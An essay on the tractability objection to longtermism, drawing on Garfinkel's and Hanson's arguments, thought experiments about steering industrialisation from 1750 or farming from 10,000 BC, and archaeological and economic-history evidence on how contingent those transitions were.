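# The tractability objection to longtermism: when a development clearly matters but no one knows how to steer it

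## What the objection says

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. The usual argument is that people who will live thousands of years from now matter, and there may be enormous numbers of them. An action that reliably improved their lives even a little could therefore do more good than almost anything whose effects end with the present generation.

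To decide what to work on, many longtermists use a scheme common in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time. They rate a problem on its importance (how much is at stake), its tractability (how much improvement one can expect from a given amount of effort) and its neglectedness (how little effort other people are already making). A problem can rate high on one of these and low on another. *Better Futures*, Forethought's series of essays on the long-run future, compares preventing catastrophes such as extinction with improving the quality of the future that people get if they avoid them. Forethought rates the quality of the future as the larger and more neglected problem but probably the less tractable one, and gives the two roughly equal priority.

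The tractability objection is that a development's importance isn't enough to show that people should work on it. Longtermists sometimes observe that a development will be transformative, meaning a change on the scale of the spread of farming or industry, after which most people live very differently. They conclude that anyone who cares about the far future should work on it. Critics reply that a person can know such a change is coming, and be right about how much it matters, and still have no clear way to make it go better.

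### The argument about AI

In 2018 Ben Garfinkel, who researches the long-run implications of artificial intelligence, gave a talk called *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* at an effective altruism conference in London. By his account, AI then received only about 5 per cent of the grants of Open Philanthropy, the leading funder in the area, but a growing number of people were changing careers to work on it. He wanted to examine the reasons before the commitment grew. He started from what he called the "AI is a big deal" argument, which has three premises: effects that carry forward to future generations matter more than effects on today's world alone; technology is likely to make the future very different, as it has made the present very different from the world of a thousand years ago; and AI stands out among technologies as likely to bring especially large changes. The conclusion is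 that working on AI is a very good way to have leverage over the future.

Garfinkel largely accepted the premises. He thought it at least physically possible to build machines that can eventually do everything people do, and he was confident that a world with such machines would be very different from ours. But he rejected the step from how much the technology will change the world to how much difference people make by working on it. A technology can change nearly everything about human life even if its early enthusiasts have no influence on where it leads.

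Garfinkel found it very difficult to imagine what individuals early in the development of electricity, the steam engine, the wheel or steel could have done to have a lasting and foreseeably positive impact. ("Foreseeably positive" means that people could have expected the good from the evidence available at the time.) He said much the same of the industrial revolution as a whole, since it is not obvious that an Englishman in 1780 who wanted to make "this industry thing" go well could have done much that would still matter today. He argued that longtermists should look for leverage, meaning a chance to influence an outcome that is still undecided, will last once settled, and will foreseeably be good or bad. He allowed that a development may have to be important in the long term to offer any leverage, but he denied that importance guarantees it.

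Garfinkel restated the analogy in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), a podcast interview that the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published in July 2020, about a year after it was recorded. The interviewer, Howie Lempel, asked whether somebody working on AI today has any real chance of affecting how it goes. Garfinkel called this a really important point and moved the analogy back to 1750. Someone who knew then that industrialisation would be very important, and who wanted to improve the world of 2000, would not have known what to do "to make things go different in a foreseeably positive way". He gave the start of farming in 10,000 BC as a more extreme case, where it is again unclear what anyone could have done to steer its long-run effects.

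The dates distinguish this objection from the more familiar complaint that it is too soon to act. Garfinkel also discussed that complaint, using the example of an ancient Greek who notices that some eels give electric shocks but has no prospect of influencing electrification in the nineteenth century. The planner of 1750 is much better placed. Industry is about to take off, and in the thought experiment the planner knows how much it will matter, which contemporaries did not.

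As Garfinkel presented it, though, the analogy relies on the lack of an obvious answer. He found it hard to imagine what the planner could do, but he told Lempel that he had not thought much about the scenario. Someone who knew the eighteenth century well might have suggestions.

### Hanson's version

The economist Robin Hanson made a separate and more sweeping argument in *Future Influence Is Hard*, also published in 2018, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was responding to a podcast interview, *Physicist Max Tegmark on Life 3.0* (Danaylov, 2018), in which Tegmark said that people alive now can make "a spectacular difference" to the future of life, on Earth and throughout much of the cosmos, for billions of years.

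Hanson asks his readers to imagine someone a thousand years ago who had a rough idea of where civilisation was heading, including the likelihood of an industrial revolution within a few millennia. Even then, he argues, such a person would have struggled to find concrete actions that would substantially change the course of events. They might have slightly improved the prospects of their family, or perhaps their nation, and most of what they could do would have brought its benefits within years or decades. He thinks the same is true of almost any time and place. So either individuals have always been able to greatly influence the distant future, which he denies, or the present is very unusual, in which case "we need concrete arguments for why today is so different".

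Garfinkel doubts this kind of influence even in the periods when one might expect it to be greatest. Hanson's claim also covers ordinary centuries, so it works as a base rate. If nearly everyone in history lacked such influence, people who believe they have it should be able to point to what has changed. He compares them with political activists, who call the current election the most important in a generation far more often than can be true.

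The demand seems fair, but the base rate behind it is less secure, since Hanson asserts it without going through cases and there may be exceptions. Garfinkel himself mentions choices around the major religions, whose effects have lasted thousands of years. Hanson also argues, without relying on a count of cases, that any influence on a remote age has to pass through the ages in between, so a person who cannot think of a way to affect the next age is even less likely to affect later ones.

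### Four claims

Both men run several doubts together. When Lempel asked what an altruist of 1750 might have tried, Garfinkel suggested a couple of projects and then gave a string of reasons for doubting them. England's dominance had faded quite a bit two hundred years later. No individual, or even large organisation, could clearly have made much difference. And the institutions of the time might have been so hard to change that the result was "a little bit determined". These are different objections, and different evidence bears on them. One can separate four claims, each of which concedes what the one before it denies:

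1. The outcome could not have gone otherwise.
2. The outcome could have gone otherwise, but no small group could have changed it.
3. A small group could have changed it, but no one could have told at the time which change was good.
4. Someone could have made a change and known it to be good, but the change would not have lasted.

Any one of these four claims, if true of a development, is enough to defeat a plan to steer it for the sake of the far future.

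The claim that the outcome was fixed is a claim about contingency, which is how much an outcome could have differed if people had acted differently. Technological determinists rate contingency low because they think technology and competition largely fix how societies develop, whatever individuals choose. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question-and-answer thread from July 2020, Garfinkel explains how this could have happened with farming. Early communities had divergent interests and little ability to coerce one another or make promises that others could rely on. If farming gave a community an edge, some community was almost bound to take it up eventually, and its neighbours then had to follow or lose influence. Farming could spread this way even though some evidence suggests that people often preferred to hunt and gather. This explains why farming spread, but it is weaker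 evidence about which kinds of farming society had to result, and a planner would also have cared about that.

An outcome can also be highly contingent without anyone being able to plan it, as when a storm decides a war. Sentience Institute's *How Tractable is Changing the Course of History?* uses "historical tractability" for the extent to which a small group of thoughtful people can deliberately change the course of history, as opposed to long-term trends, luck, or deliberate efforts that are hard for outsiders to influence. Opponents are another obstacle. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes the present world as the product of billions of years of competition, which can be seen as a struggle to control the future. Anyone who joins that struggle should expect rivals to work against them, and most contestants lose.

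The claim about which change was good concerns knowledge. Philosophers call it cluelessness when someone has no adequate basis for judging whether an action's total effects are good or bad. A planner in that position might have plenty of power but no reason to use it in one direction over another. Garfinkel raised a version of this problem in his 2018 talk, saying that if you fix one feature of the world while everything around it changes dramatically, it is very hard to guess whether you will have fixed the right one.

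The last claim concerns persistence, which is how long an action's effect lasts before later events cancel it. The extreme case is lock-in, where some feature of the world, such as an institution or a set of values, becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Judging from the historical record, Garfinkel thinks that norms and institutions tend to drift even without strong competitive pressure, and that they drifted more before writing existed. A few religious and philosophical traditions have survived for a couple of thousand years, though in altered forms. The essay *How can we influence the long-term future?* separates doubt about persistence from doubt about knowledge. It argues that the values of future people will probably mutate in many ways before the world reaches any steady state and, separately, that the ripple effects of present actions are hard or impossible to predict.

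### An invented example

A small calculation shows how the four claims bear on a decision. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a transformative development can end in one of two ways, and that the better outcome is worth S more per year than the worse one. A group can shift the probability of the better outcome by an amount m. The group intends to shift it upwards but may have misread the situation, so the shift goes the intended way with probability q and the opposite way with probability 1 − q. The expected shift is qm − (1 − q)m, which simplifies to m(2q − 1). If the effect lasts D years, then:

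expected benefit = S × m(2q − 1) × D

Let S be 1,000,000 units of value per year, m be 0.001 (a tenth of a percentage point) and D be 100 years. If the group has no idea which direction is good, q is 0.5, so the bracket and the expected benefit are both 0, however large S is. If the group is right slightly more often than not, with q at 0.6, the bracket is 0.2 and the expected benefit is 200 units a year, or 20,000 over the century. If q is 0.4, the expected harm is 20,000 units over the century.

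If the outcome was fixed, m is zero. If it was open but beyond the power of a small group, m for that group is zero or close to it. If we don't know which change is good, q is 0.5. If the change fades, D is small. When the effect lasts one year instead of 100, the 20,000 falls to 200. The "AI is a big deal" argument establishes a large S but provides no information about m, q or D.

A longtermist can reply that larger stakes make up for weaker influence. If the group can shift the probability by only one in a million, a thousandth of the original m, then a stake a thousand times larger brings the expected benefit back to 20,000, and longtermists think the stakes are much larger than that. So showing that influence is difficult does not by itself defeat the argument from importance. The critic has to show that m, 2q − 1 or D is zero, or that their product shrinks about as fast as the stakes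 grow. The longtermist's argument is most vulnerable to q, because a value even slightly below 0.5 turns a very large S into a very large expected harm.

The formula is crude. It gives a mistaken shift the same size as a successful one, holds S constant from year to year, and leaves out what the same effort could have achieved elsewhere.

### What the objection does not claim

Garfinkel still saw a case for working on AI. He told the 2018 audience that he was fairly optimistic about work on AI safety, which aims to make systems behave as their designers intend, and on AI governance, which concerns the rules and institutions around them. He knew of no "slam-dunks" for improving the long-run future in any field, so he thought a field with at least plausible ways of having an effect stood "head and shoulders above" most alternatives. He also considered the field very neglected, and guessed that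 fewer than a hundred people in the world were then working on AI safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind. In 2020 he put the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, which he thought was more than high enough to justify a lot of work.

He wanted a more specific argument than "AI will change everything". He considered three ways AI might do lasting harm or good (instability, lock-in and accidents) and judged that nobody had yet published a decisive case for any of them.

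The objection is also weaker against some longtermist projects than others. In questions after the talk, Garfinkel said that no cause had a decisive argument behind it, but that one could at least put a rough lower bound on the usefulness of work on nuclear war or pandemics. Nuclear war has almost happened before, and he thought it was hard to be more than 99 per cent sure that people would recover from one. These are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Few people doubt that avoiding extinction is better, and extinction is permanent, so most of the remaining doubt is about whether a small group can reduce the risk at all.

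Hanson also allows that influence is possible, but he thinks any one person's influence will most likely be quite minor. He advises people to identify the most likely scenarios and then choose among small variations on them.

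## The thought experiment: planning from 1750 or 10,000 BC

### What the planner knows

Whether the planner of 1750 has any good options depends heavily on what we assume the planner knows. Garfinkel assumes the planner knows only that industry is coming and will matter enormously. The planner doesn't know that coal and later oil will power most of it, that burning them will warm the climate, or that Britain will lead for a time and then fall back. This seems the right amount of knowledge for Garfinkel's purpose, because the "AI is a big deal" argument also establishes that a change will be large without establishing what form it will take.

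If the planner knows less than this, the critic wins too easily. Few people in the eighteenth century expected the future to differ radically from their own time. An ordinary altruist of 1750 would have failed to steer industrialization because they didn't see it coming, so we can learn little from that failure about people who do foresee a major change.

Suppose instead that the planner has a history book covering the next 250 years. In the invented calculation above, q (the probability that a push goes the right way) rises close to 1, at least for harms that the book traces to a clear cause. But m, the size of the push, might stay tiny. The planner would still have to persuade mine owners and the governments of rival countries to give up cheap power because of warming that nobody could yet measure. Even with perfect foresight, it would be doubtful whether the planner could change much and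 whether any change would last.

A correct forecast can still mislead. Someone in 1800 who predicted that engines would make working horses obsolete would have been right eventually, but over the next hundred years mines and railways increased the demand for horses. Their numbers began to fall only in the twentieth century. A reformer who relied on the forecast might have stopped campaigning for working horses shortly before their numbers rose greatly.

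### Levers in 1750

In the interview by Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel first suggested influencing which country took the lead. Industrialisation opened a wide gap between countries, and England, which industrialised first, became extremely dominant over the rest of Europe and especially Asia. Someone who thought a particular country would use that position best could have tried to help it take the lead. Garfinkel had doubts about this, partly because England's lead later faded.

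A country's loss of dominance is weaker evidence against lasting effects than it looks, because the country can leave behind languages, borders and legal systems that may last much longer. Picking the country seems to me the harder part of the plan.

In 1750 British merchants were shipping enslaved Africans across the Atlantic on a large scale, and within about sixty years the British navy was suppressing the same trade. A planner who judged countries by their conduct in 1750 could hardly have predicted that reversal, and so had little basis for backing or opposing Britain.

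Garfinkel's second idea was to help techniques spread faster. This might have narrowed the gap between early and late industrialisers, and so reduced the power of the early ones over the rest. But useful techniques tend to spread anyway. If a technique would have reached a country by 1850 without help, a planner who brings it there in 1830 speeds its arrival by twenty years. People living in those years benefit, but a longtermist cares about how much of the benefit remains by 2000. Faster spread might also have armed more countries for the next war instead of evening out power between them, because better ironworking also makes better guns.

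Garfinkel also mentioned speeding up economic growth, either by spreading innovations or by helping to make them, since some people argue that faster growth has good long-run effects. In the question-and-answer thread, he says he is probably more concerned than the typical effective altruist about growth slowing and technology stagnating, though he hadn't thought much about it. Of his three suggestions, this one has the strongest case for a lasting effect, because people can build on early gains. It is harder to show that the effect would be good, because an industrial revolution that starts ten years sooner brings forward both vaccines and machine guns. Whether that is good depends partly on whether people's ability to manage new technology also arrives sooner.

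Animal welfare offers a way to influence the future that Garfinkel did not mention. Britain was a world power around 1800, and its laws and trade rules affected farming abroad, so its livestock rules might have shaped how farming developed elsewhere. Reformers had some limited support for such rules. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had asked in 1789 whether animals can suffer, and Parliament rejected an animal welfare bill in 1800 before passing its first one in 1822.

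Promoting a stronger norm against cruelty to animals in 1800 seems fairly safe, since it is hard to see how it would have made the world of 2000 worse, but it would have been difficult to know which practices to target. Factory farms, which now hold vast numbers of animals, appeared roughly 150 years later and depended on antibiotics and vitamins that nobody in 1800 had imagined. People at the time objected mostly to cruelty they could see, and a law written for cart horses and fighting cocks might not have covered hens in a shed. A broader principle that animal suffering matters in itself would have covered them, but it would have had to survive 150 years of growing demand for cheap meat.

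Garfinkel's discussion of lock-in, elsewhere in the interview, may contain the best eighteenth-century example of lasting influence. He observed that decisions made in designing the United States constitution have lasted for hundreds of years and influenced other countries that modelled their systems on it. A fairly small group made those decisions less than forty years after 1750, so it is too strong to claim that nobody in the period could do anything lasting. Still, the framers were not trying to steer industry, and the text they agreed on also required the return of people who had escaped from slavery.

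### Competition and drift in 10,000 BC

Farming is the more extreme case because the planner faces competition between communities and then some 12,000 years of cultural change. Garfinkel calls the world of 10,000 BC highly "anarchic", a term from international relations for independent groups with no authority above them.

Suppose, for example, that a region has 200 communities, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of taking up farming in any given century, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does so in the first century is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500. Now suppose that a planner persuades 180 of the communities to renounce farming for good. The chance that the other 20 all abstain for a century is 36 per cent, but the chance that they all abstain for ten centuries is again about 1 in 28,500. So even a planner who won over nine-tenths of the region would probably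 only delay farming.

Once one community farms, its neighbours come under pressure to farm too, because any that abstains alone will become weaker relative to the rest. If farming lets a community's population grow 0.1 percentage points a year faster than its neighbours', the ratio of its population to theirs will be about 2.7 times higher after 1,000 years and about 20 times higher after 3,000.

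This pressure applies only to practices that give a group an advantage. A planner might therefore try to change something that makes no difference to a community's strength, such as a story or a rule about how to treat strangers. Competition wouldn't remove it, but it could still change by chance. Garfinkel points out that no formal political institution has survived largely intact for more than a few thousand years. A norm with a 1 per cent chance of being lost in each 25-year generation would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting from 1750 to 2000, but less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting from 10,000 BC to 2000.

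Competition tends to settle the features that affect a group's strength, and the remaining features drift. To have a lasting effect, the planner would need to introduce a practice that helps its adopters and that people would not have found anyway. Writing is useful and slows drift, but several societies invented it independently. Introducing it early would have given people writing sooner without obviously changing which kinds of society followed.

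A theory called military–economic adaptationism generalises the first half of this argument. According to the theory, economic and military competition can constrain societies and their technologies so tightly that they follow a more or less determined path. The theory still allows for human choice, but how much depends on the scale. Competition may leave few alternatives to farming over thousands of years and whole continents, but people in one valley over one century may have real choices about what to grow, who owns the land and who does the work. This makes planning difficult for longtermists, because they want large-scale effects and most of the choices are at the small scale.

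Some writers reject even this much determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of common scenarios in writing on AI risk, attributes major innovations both to technology and to the organised groups that promote or resist it. It cites the historian Alex Roland, who argued in *War and Technology* (2016) that military technologies are not inevitable and that people can resist the forces behind them. Its main example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons and whose success encouraged governments and businesses to spend heavily on science with military uses. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that nothing could have gone otherwise, but it is less useful to the planner of 10,000 BC, because the governments and large industries in the example had no counterpart before farming.

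### Saving a child 10,000 years ago

Making the same history happen sooner is easier than changing which kind of society results, the aim discussed so far. In *Flow-through effects of saving a life through the ages on life-years lived* (2018), Carl Shulman estimates the effects of rescuing a drowning child 10,000 years ago.

He assumes a world population of a little over 7 million, a thousandth of the modern figure. Food was scarce, so an extra person eventually meant that someone else died of famine or disease, and he counts the rescue as adding only 20 years of life overall. For those 20 years the world has about one seven-millionth more people, and he assumes that it produces slightly more and so makes slightly faster technical progress. He reduces the gain to one ten-millionth because land and other inputs have not grown with the population. Over 20 years, that gain adds up to 1/500,000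 of a year, so history from then on runs about one minute ahead.

A minute matters because so many people are alive at the end. If the whole path of population moves earlier by a time δ, the extra life lived up to a given date is roughly:

extra life-years = δ × (population at the end − population at the start)

If the final population is about 7 billion and δ is 1/500,000 of a year, the result is about 14,000 life-years, or 700 times the 20 years that the rescue added at the time. Accounting for the starting population subtracts only about 14 life-years. Shulman thinks the multiplier could be far higher for a population moving into empty land, and suggests that it may well have exceeded 100,000 for the first small groups to settle the Americas.

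The estimate assumes that more people produce faster technical progress. Shulman supports this assumption with a comparison, drawn from Michael Kremer and Jared Diamond, of five regions that rising seas cut off from one another after the last ice age. By about 1500 the largest, Eurasia and Africa together, had the most advanced technology, followed in order of size by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, where the population had died out. The comparison covers only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he had spent some weeks on Kremer's idea that population and technology drive each other's growth, and that many of the economic historians he read were sceptical of it.

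The gain also depends on the one-minute lead being permanent. If someone else would have had the same ideas shortly afterwards, the lead shrinks. And if a future technology ends humanity soon after its invention, reaching every technology a minute sooner also brings the end a minute sooner, which cancels the gain.

Even if the estimate is right, the rescuer could not have foreseen the benefit. Shulman himself says that prehistoric people could not have recognised technical progress. The rescuer had a good reason to save the child, but that reason had nothing to do with the twenty-first century, so the rescue fails Garfinkel's test.

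Garfinkel's planner, however, knows more than the rescuer did. Someone in 10,000 BC who knew that farming was coming, and understood that techniques accumulate and support ever larger populations, could have inferred that saving lives and producing more food would bring that future closer. If additional lives are good, the planner had at least one option with foreseeably good effects. But almost any useful work would have had those effects, and none of it would have changed what farming societies were like. Shulman similarly thinks that a small contribution to growth can have lasting effects because output leads to more output. He thinks the effects of trying to shape a culture tend to fade, since selection changes the culture, other people come up with the same ideas independently, and books and religions disappear.

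### The longtermist of 1600

There is also a dispute about whether people in 1600 could have recognised a good opportunity at the time. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), William MacAskill separated two beliefs that longtermists often hold together: strong longtermism, which says that the value of our actions depends mainly on their effects on the very long-run future, and the belief that we are living at the most influential time ever. His impression was that many longtermists he knew gave the second belief a probability above 30 per cent.

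MacAskill thinks the evidence that we live at the most influential time is too weak. One of his arguments considers a well-educated, wealthy altruist living in Europe in 1600. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument, this person could not have known about the best opportunities to shape the long-run future. Most existential risks of the time, such as an asteroid collision, were impossible to prevent. MacAskill infers that people's influence has grown over time and expects the trend to continue, so that later people will be better placed than we are. If so, there is a case for saving resources for them.

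One critic answered that the altruist of 1600 could have built a movement of like-minded people and supported young institutions such as experimental science, which had a fair chance of mattering for centuries. MacAskill did not think anyone in 1600 could have known this was a good way to influence the long-run future. The critic replied that longtermism is the philosophy of a narrow circle today, just as Baconian science (the programme of systematic experiment associated with Francis Bacon) was in 1600. The critic concluded that we should compare a specialist today with one of the few people in 1600 who had already taken up the new ideas.

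This reply has some force. Bacon did expect organised inquiry to improve human life, so at least one person of the period foresaw a benefit of roughly the right kind. The year 1600 is slightly too early, since his best-known works on the subject appeared in 1605 and 1620, but moving the altruist forward by a generation would fix that. The bigger problem is that other small groups in Europe, such as alchemists and astrologers, also believed they had found something of great importance, and a donor would have needed a way to tell them from the Baconians. The comparison shows that a small group can be right about what will matter for centuries, but not how often such groups are right, which a longtermist today also needs to know.

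In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Andreas Mogensen argues that MacAskill's definition of an influential time is too ambiguous for the argument from the historical trend to work. The example of 1600 can support more than one conclusion. Later generations know more and have more resources, so together they can probably do more. But the first few people to work on a neglected problem often achieve more per person than those who join once the field is crowded. An altruist in 1600 might therefore have been in an excellent position as an individual, even if their generation as a whole could do little, provided that they knew which problem to work on.

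### How much the exercise can show

Hindsight distorts these judgements in both directions. The spread of farming and industry can look inevitable because it happened, which makes it easy to dismiss alternatives that people of the time took seriously. Hindsight can also make an opportunity look obvious when it wasn't, as with science in 1600. Someone who asks what the planner should have done already knows which small movements grew and which died out, and that knowledge is hard to set aside.

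The conclusion also depends on the choice of examples. Garfinkel picked electricity, steam, the wheel and steel, which are general-purpose technologies with many inventors and users and no central decision-maker. Someone who began with written constitutions or the founding of religions would be more hopeful about individual influence. Neither list is a fair sample of the past. The technologies are probably a better comparison for a general argument about a new technology, but they don't show that every kind of development is equally hard to steer.

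The lack of an obvious plan is stronger evidence the harder people have looked for one, and they don't seem to have looked very hard. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Garfinkel then worked, have talked informally about what it would have meant to make the industrial revolution go well, but nobody appears to have studied the question seriously. A better test would be to give historians of the period only the sources available in 1750 and the fact that industry was coming, and ask them to write plans. Other historians could then judge which plans had a chance of working, and whether anyone at the time could have known it.

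## Historical evidence on whether farming and industry could have taken another course

Archaeologists and economic historians have argued for decades about why farming and industry began, and their work bears on whether the outcome was inevitable. Some features of a development may be inevitable even if others are not. Industry, for instance, might have been bound to emerge, but not to start in Britain or to use child labor in its mills. Inevitability is therefore a separate question for whether the change would have come at all, when and where it would have come, and what kind of society it would have brought.

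### How often farming began

People invented farming many times. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, count at least 11 regions where people independently domesticated plants or animals. Most of this domestication happened in two periods, about 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and about 7,000 to 4,000 years ago.

The crops are good evidence that these beginnings were independent. Farmers in eastern North America started about 6,000 years ago with sunflower, goosefoot, marsh elder and a local squash. Maize arrived from Mexico about 4,000 years later and remained a minor crop for most of the next thousand years. If these farmers had learned from Mexico, we would expect their first crops to include Mexican ones. *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001)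 reports a similar pattern at seven fairly well-understood centres. Each had its own crops, and none seems to have had farming neighbours when farming began there.

Humans lived by hunting and gathering for more than 95 per cent of the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed. Many separate peoples then took up farming within a few thousand years of one another, which would be a strange coincidence if their reasons were purely local. Richerson and his co-authors think the common cause was the climate. Ice cores from Greenland record violent swings in temperature during the last ice age, some lasting only a decade or two. Sediments off the coast of California suggest that water temperature swung by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, against about 2°C in the Holocene, the warm and stable period that began about 11,600 years ago. The ice-age air also held less carbon dioxide,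 which plants need to grow. People take thousands of years to build a way of life around a few crops, and on this account the ice-age climate never stayed stable for that long.

The Natufians, who lived in the eastern Mediterranean, seem to fit this account. They settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley during a warm spell, then became mobile again when the cold returned. Their successors domesticated the same plants after the cold ended. The planner of 10,000 BC would have lived in the last few centuries of that cold spell.

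A rival explanation is that the population grew slowly until hunting and gathering could no longer feed everyone. Richerson and colleagues reply that populations grow much too fast for this to explain the timing. They use the standard logistic model, in which a population grows at a rate r when food is plentiful and slows as it approaches the most that the land can feed. The time it takes to rise from a fraction p₀ of that maximum to a fraction p is:

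T = (1/r) × ln[p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p))]

A population with a maximum growth rate (r) of 1 per cent a year would grow from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of its maximum size in about 920 years. Even 10,000 people would fill the whole of the Old World in only about 1,400 years. Behaviourally modern humans had some 30,000 years before the Holocene, so population pressure on land must have been common long before anyone farmed.

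This is a good argument against slow population growth as the trigger, but it doesn't establish that climate was the whole cause. Larson's group, which includes Richerson, treats the causes as an open problem. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food, reports no consensus among specialists. *Unravelling domestication* argues that no single cause could fit places as different as tropical forests, deserts and high mountains. The climate hypothesis explains the absence of earlier farming better than it explains why a particular people started when they did.

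The dispute makes little difference, though, to whether a planner could have prevented farming. It began separately in so many places that stopping it in one would have left the others. The 11 cases are not quite independent, since they all followed the same change in climate. Farming might never have spread if the ice age had continued, but nobody in 10,000 BC could have prolonged it.

The timing in any one region was much less fixed. The Jomon people of Japan lived in settled villages and used large amounts of pottery 11,000 years ago, yet they grew no clearly domesticated plants until about 3,000 years ago. Most of western North America and Australia had no farming until Europeans arrived. Farmers in parts of the American Great Basin and southern Sweden went back to hunting and gathering for a time, although such reversals are rare. Richerson and his co-authors conclude that any stage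 of the process could be several thousand years longer or shorter. A planner might therefore have brought farming to a valley much sooner, or kept it out much longer until larger farming populations nearby put the valley under pressure.

The planner would also have had trouble finding a decision to influence. According to Larson and colleagues, wheat, barley and rice took roughly 2,000 to 4,000 years to evolve into plants whose ripe seeds stay on the stalk. People probably caused this by accident, because someone harvesting with a sickle loses the seeds that fall and carries home the ones that don't. Farmers may have chosen more deliberately with squashes, since they could taste which fruits were bitter and save seed from the others.

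Farming also left room for different ways of living. People in the Near East settled down before they farmed, while people in Mexico grew squash for about 4,000 years before they had a full farming economy based on maize and beans. Over longer periods, many farming societies became more alike. Richerson and Boyd, in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, describe a general move from small kin-based groups to vast societies with complex institutions, and states with rulers and taxes arose separately in Mesopotamia, China and the Americas. But the cities of the Indus valley have left no clear trace of kings or palaces, and the choice between plough and hoe may have affected how women and men divided their work. I think the arrival of farming was close to inevitable, the rise of large states somewhat less so, and the way people lived in them far from inevitable.

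### Whether early farmers lived worse than foragers

A planner who wanted to help would need to know whether farming made people better off, and for a long time it may have made many of them worse off. In *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, Wells and Stock (2020) try to explain why early farming populations grew while their skeletons showed signs of worsening health. The populations grew mainly because women had babies at shorter intervals, which more than made up for any rise in deaths. Farmers got more energy from their food, but they had a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine and, in settled villages, more infections. Wells and Stock propose that farmers' bodies therefore put more energy into fighting disease and having children, and less into growth and upkeep.

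Researchers often use height as a measure of health, because illness and poor food in childhood stunt growth. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* compares the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their genes. After adjustment for ancestry, early farmers were on average 2.82 cm shorter than expected, relative to people who lived before farming. This result is weak evidence on its own, because a gap at least this large would turn up about 12 per cent of the time if there were no real difference (P = 0.12).

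It does agree with much other work. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examines 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and describes stunted growth among early farmers, followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that most later studies confirm the fall in height that researchers first noticed in the 1980s, though heights in a few places held steady or rose. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* puts more weight on the exceptions and says that in many regions foragers and farmers differed less than the classic studies implied.

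Skeletons can also mislead. Wells and Stock point out that people who survive an infection may live longer in poor condition, so people in a population with more marks of disease don't always die younger. Bones also show little about how people spent their days. Among the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm, those who farm more have less time to sit and rest, according to *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*.

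*The Ant and the Grasshopper* connects the invention of farming to seasons, which could explain why people accepted a worse diet. Where winters or dry months were harsh, people gained by settling down and storing food because they could eat steadily through the year, even if they ate less on average. If that's right, the first farmers may have made a reasonable choice, and a planner who talked them out of farming could have left them hungrier in the bad months.

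This makes it harder to say what the planner should have wanted. Helping communities produce more food looked fairly safe when we assumed only that additional lives are good. It looks less safe if many of the additional people were stunted and often ill. Opposing farming, however, would at best have delayed both farming and its later benefits. Skeletal evidence can't settle whether a larger population in worse health is an improvement, because that is an ethical question.

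The planner might have done better to work on how people farmed. Villages could have kept animals away from living quarters and waste away from drinking water, and continued to fish and gather as well as farm. Customs that reduced disease would also have helped villages grow, so competition would have favoured those customs. If recovery really took 6,000 years, speeding it up would have achieved a great deal. But nobody in 10,000 BC knew what caused infections, so someone would have had to discover by trial and error which customs worked, and then persuade others to adopt them without being able to explain why they worked.

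### Why Britain industrialised first

Farming began independently at least 11 times, but machine industry did so only once, in Britain. Other countries could then buy British machines and hire British mechanics, so we can't observe whether or when they would have industrialized on their own.

Economic historians have mostly asked why Britain industrialized first. Crafts (1975), in *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, thinks this question, as usually posed, has no answer. Like earlier writers, he treats two spinning machines, James Hargreaves's jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame, as the decisive inventions. He argues that invention is partly random. Economic conditions and scientific knowledge affect how hard people search and what they are likely to find, but they don't determine who finds it first. He compares this to football, where Walsall, a minor club, once beat Arsenal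 2–0 in the FA Cup, and nobody concludes that Walsall would have won most of a long series of matches.

Suppose, using invented figures, that inventors in Britain have a 3 per cent chance each year of producing the decisive machines, and inventors in France a 2 per cent chance. The chance that neither country succeeds within a century is (0.97 × 0.98)^100, or about 0.6 per cent, so the machines are almost certain to come. But Britain gets there first only about 60 per cent of the time. If we swap the two countries' chances, Britain still comes first about 39 per cent of the time. So if we began by thinking these two cases equally likely, learning that Britain came first should make us only about 60 per cent confident that Britain had the better chance.

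Crafts also gives reasons to think that the two countries were close. He cites figures from the economist Walt Rostow showing that total production rose by 69 per cent in France and 67 per cent in Britain between 1700 and 1780. Scholars have since revised many estimates of eighteenth-century growth, so this comparison is only rough. Crafts adds that France granted more patents than Britain in the first half of the century, and that French inventors came very close to inventing the jenny at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s.

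One objection is that Britain led in coal, iron and steam as well as spinning. If Britain and France had competed in ten separate contests at even odds, Britain would have won nine or more only about 1 per cent of the time. Crafts answers that the contests were not separate, because an early success can greatly raise the chance of later ones. The historian David Landes nonetheless objected that so large a change calls for large causes. Crafts convinces me that Britain's victory can't prove it had the better chance at the outset, but I find his argument a weaker reason to think that France really was its equal.

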